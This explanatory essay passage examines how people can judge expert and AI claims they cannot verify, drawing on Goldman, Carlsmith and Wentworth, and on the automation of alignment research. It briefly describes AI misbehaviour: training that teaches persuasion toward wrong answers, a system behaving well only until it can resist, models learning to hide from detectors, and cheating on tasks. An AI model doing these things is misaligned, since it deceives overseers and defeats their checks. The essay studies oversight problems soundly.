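On the first kind, Goldman suggests that a novice can notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other never replies, even if the novice can't assess the rebuttals. He warns against relying on quick, smooth answers, because debaters and coached witnesses can learn to give them. Language models give such answers on almost any subject, whether or not the answers are right.

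Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs as evidence that interests can bias conclusions. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI system can be biased without having anything to gain in the ordinary sense, because training that rewards approval can teach it to persuade people of wrong answers. Its developer also profits when customers trust it.

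### When agreement adds nothing

Agreement is the easiest of these kinds of evidence to produce with AI, since anyone can run a thousand copies of a model and count the votes. Goldman shows when the extra votes are worthless. Let $H$ be the claim, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ mean that the first and second reviewers accept it. Someone who hears both verdicts should multiply the odds on $H$ by

$$\frac{\Pr(R_1 \mid H)}{\Pr(R_1 \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{\Pr(R_2 \mid R_1, H)}{\Pr(R_2 \mid R_1, \neg H)}.$$

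The second fraction is 1 if the second reviewer is equally likely to agree with the first whether the first is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. A guru's disciples are the obvious case, but a reflector doesn't have to agree every time. If someone agrees with the first reviewer 40% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, their agreement also adds no evidence.

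Suppose a model accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true. The model's acceptance raises that chance to 75%. How much a second reviewer's acceptance adds depends on how often that reviewer accepts the true and false claims that the first has already accepted.

| Second reviewer | Accepts true claims (%) | Accepts false claims (%) | Chance the claim is true (%) |
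|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with the same error rates | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| Partly independent | 95 | 76 | 79 |
| A copy that always agrees | 100 | 100 | 75 |

A thousand copies that always agree would leave the figure at 75%.

Even models from different companies may have learned the same mistakes from the same books and papers. Suppose ten companies had each trained a model only on what cardiologists had published by 1985. All ten models might have endorsed the heart drugs, and their agreement would mostly have reflected what cardiologists believed at the time.

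Goldman thinks a second expert's opinion is worth having if that expert could have caught the first one's mistake. The second expert might have done a separate experiment, or listened to the first expert's reasons and looked for objections the first had never considered. A checker can measure this ability in AI reviewers by collecting false claims that the first reviewer accepted and counting how many the second rejects. This test also gives some protection against missing premises, provided that some of the test arguments have one.

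### Track records made on easier questions

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice can judge one without the expert's knowledge, because some claims start out beyond a novice's reach and later become easy to check. Almost nobody in 2001 could have worked out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that other people don't.

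Developers can give an AI system a long track record by testing it on thousands of problems with known answers. But by the rule of thumb for sampling, the system would have to complete about three million tasks without a mistake before a developer could rule out an error rate above one in a million with 95% confidence.

The bigger difficulty is that a checker wants to rely on the system's record for a different kind of question. Questions with answer keys are often ones that people could settle without the system. Performance can fall even between two versions of the same task. GPT-4o, for example, was worse at judging solutions when the errors occurred naturally than when they were planted. A good record on exam questions is even weaker evidence that a system will notice a missing premise, because exam writers try to supply everything needed for the answer.

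### Refusing to be persuaded

Some people don't let arguments they can't assess change their minds. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander calls this policy *epistemic learned helplessness*. In his essay of that name, he describes finding Immanuel Velikovsky's fringe version of ancient history convincing. The rebuttals then convinced him too, and the replies to the rebuttals won him back. He concluded that in a field he didn't know, he couldn't judge who was right by whether an argument convinced him.

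This follows from the rule for updating odds. If a person finds false arguments as convincing as true ones, the fraction is 1 and the odds should not change. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the model Haiku accepted wrong answers on the harder exam at least as readily as right ones. On the graduate science questions, though, its acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was right, so ignoring every argument there would have meant losing good evidence.

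The policy therefore makes sense in some fields and not in others. People can find out which by testing themselves on arguments with known answers. Without this test, they may use the policy to ignore anything unwelcome.

Even where this policy applies, someone who refuses to update keeps their starting opinion, which may be wrong. A doctor in 1985 who dismissed every unfamiliar argument would have dismissed the objection that nobody had tested whether the heart drugs saved lives, and would have kept prescribing them. A milder policy would avoid this by treating an argument the doctor couldn't assess as a possible reason to ask for a trial, but not as enough to change a prescription.

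### Research that produces no result to observe

The policy is hardest to apply when there is no settled opinion and nobody can run a trial. This is true of parts of *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. AI companies hope to have AI systems do much of this research.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this plan in a series of essays called *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He distinguishes *output-focused* evaluation, which examines the work, from *process-focused* evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. A student who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check its equations or find out who wrote it. Most people do both, and rely more on the process as the output gets harder to judge. Researchers reviewing a colleague's paper usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right.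 They have less such evidence about an AI system.

Carlsmith then sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work by a score that should go up, and ordinary science by experiments and mathematics, which leave room for interpretation but have settled many disputes. They evaluate what he calls *conceptual research*, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, mainly by thinking and arguing about it, and they go on disagreeing. Alignment includes all three kinds. Researchers can measure how often a model cheats on its tasks much more easily than they can check whether a list of possible disasters is complete. He counts the 2018 proposal for debate as conceptual work too, though people have since run experiments on it.

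His plan is to automate the experimental part first. AI systems could run a very large number of experiments on oversight methods and on models' internal workings, and people could use the results to decide how far to trust the systems with conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that the first stage won't need big conceptual advances that nobody can test.

One critic replied that ordinary science also relies on conceptual judgment, and gave an example. He had looked up how long cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, and found one figure of about 1 millisecond and another of about 10. Repeating both experiments would confirm both numbers. His explanation was that one experiment had timed how quickly the chemical left the gap between two cells, on the unstated premise that this is the same as being reabsorbed. Carlsmith answered that once someone suggests this, further experiments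 can test it. The critic agreed that he can usually verify a system's answer when it identifies something missing from an analysis, but he has no way to verify an answer that nothing is missing.

### Hiring someone for work you can't judge

John Wentworth is more pessimistic. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023), he argues that outsourcing intellectual work you couldn't have done yourself goes badly by default. He thinks that when it succeeds, usually the client could have done the work, needed only to keep up appearances, or was buying something so standard that other experts would notice if it was wrong. Wentworth's uncle hired someone to write a customer-tracking app for his septic business. The uncle could see that the app was slow and buggy, but beforehand he couldn't tell a good developer from a bad one.

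In the comments, Jonathan Paulson objected that this proves too much, because Tim Cook couldn't design an iPhone and Apple sells plenty of them. johnswentworth replied that a leader needs to be able to do each piece, and that he thought Steve Jobs basically could. A better answer came from another commenter, DirectedEvolution, who argued that a non-expert can commission anything whose success is easy to see. Nobody had to understand rocketry to see that astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home. But Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine at any price, because nobody in his day had a standard way to test whether a medicine worked.

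Wentworth broadly accepted this and added that as people understand alignment better, they can verify more of the research and so delegate more of it. That seems right, but it requires people to keep doing some of the research themselves. Good behavior during testing also doesn't show success the way an astronaut's return to Earth does, because the failure many researchers fear most is a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop. Waiting to see whether a system fails this way would be a very bad way to check an argument that it won't.

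### Training a system to judge better than its trainers

If people can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones, it is unclear how they could train an AI system to do so. In an online exchange, a sceptic gave the example of a foundation that in 2020 expects human-level AI around 2050. The foundation holds an essay contest to find out what it has got wrong, and its judges keep giving the prize to essays that say there is even less to worry about. The sceptic asked how anyone could use those judges' verdicts to train a system that would tell the foundation it was mistaken.

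A defender of automated research agreed that training a system to repeat people's current opinions would fail, and proposed training it to imitate how careful people improve their opinions. For example, a system that faithfully simulates a top researcher working for three months could help build and check one that simulates six months of work, and so on up to decades. Each system would be only slightly more capable than the one that checked it. People's main job would be to make sure the first system was not secretly working against them.

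Other participants doubted almost every stage. Several people working for three months can't always replace one person working for six, because some thoughts have to come one after another. Small errors could add up, although the defender expected faithful simulations to look out for them. The first system might also be untrustworthy already. If developers detect this and train against it, they may only teach the system to hide it. One participant replied that developers should use the detector only to reject bad systems, then start again with a different method, which gives a system less opportunity to learn to fool the detector. That would help, but developers who keep rejecting systems until one passes can still end up with a bad one that the detector misses.

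The defender's case depends on the untested premise that a system which updates its views sensibly where people can follow its reasoning will also do so where they can't. The sceptic's question is still a good one, but it doesn't show that judges can never be surpassed, since scientists regularly establish things nobody knew before.

An AI researcher used this fact to suggest where training methods might come from. Scientists test ideas against results, review one another's work, and spend years on problems they care about before sharing what they find. Investors also bet on ideas before the results are in. He was sceptical of peer review, because people learn to produce whatever reviewers like, and was most hopeful about honest long-term work and markets. A commenter objected that philosophical questions offer no results to test ideas against and nothing for a market to pay out on. That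 leaves mainly honest researchers, and the original question was whether an AI system is one. Even in science, some other commenters had seen colleagues leave awkward details out of papers or oversell their results.

### Two tests of AI researchers

Two pieces of work from 2026 fall on opposite sides of Carlsmith's distinction. In August, Anthropic's automated researchers worked on problems where the company could score them on measurable failures. In July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues) described two cases in which AI agents took on the research questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

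The July cases are too few to support a general conclusion. People who have worked on a question themselves may be hard on anyone who answers it differently, but they know which choices matter and can object to a weakness that no scoring rule covers. With a numerical score, people can compare many more attempts without relying on the authors' opinion. However, a better score shows that the research has made AI systems safer only if the measured failure represents the failures people care about, and the score can't be used to test that premise.
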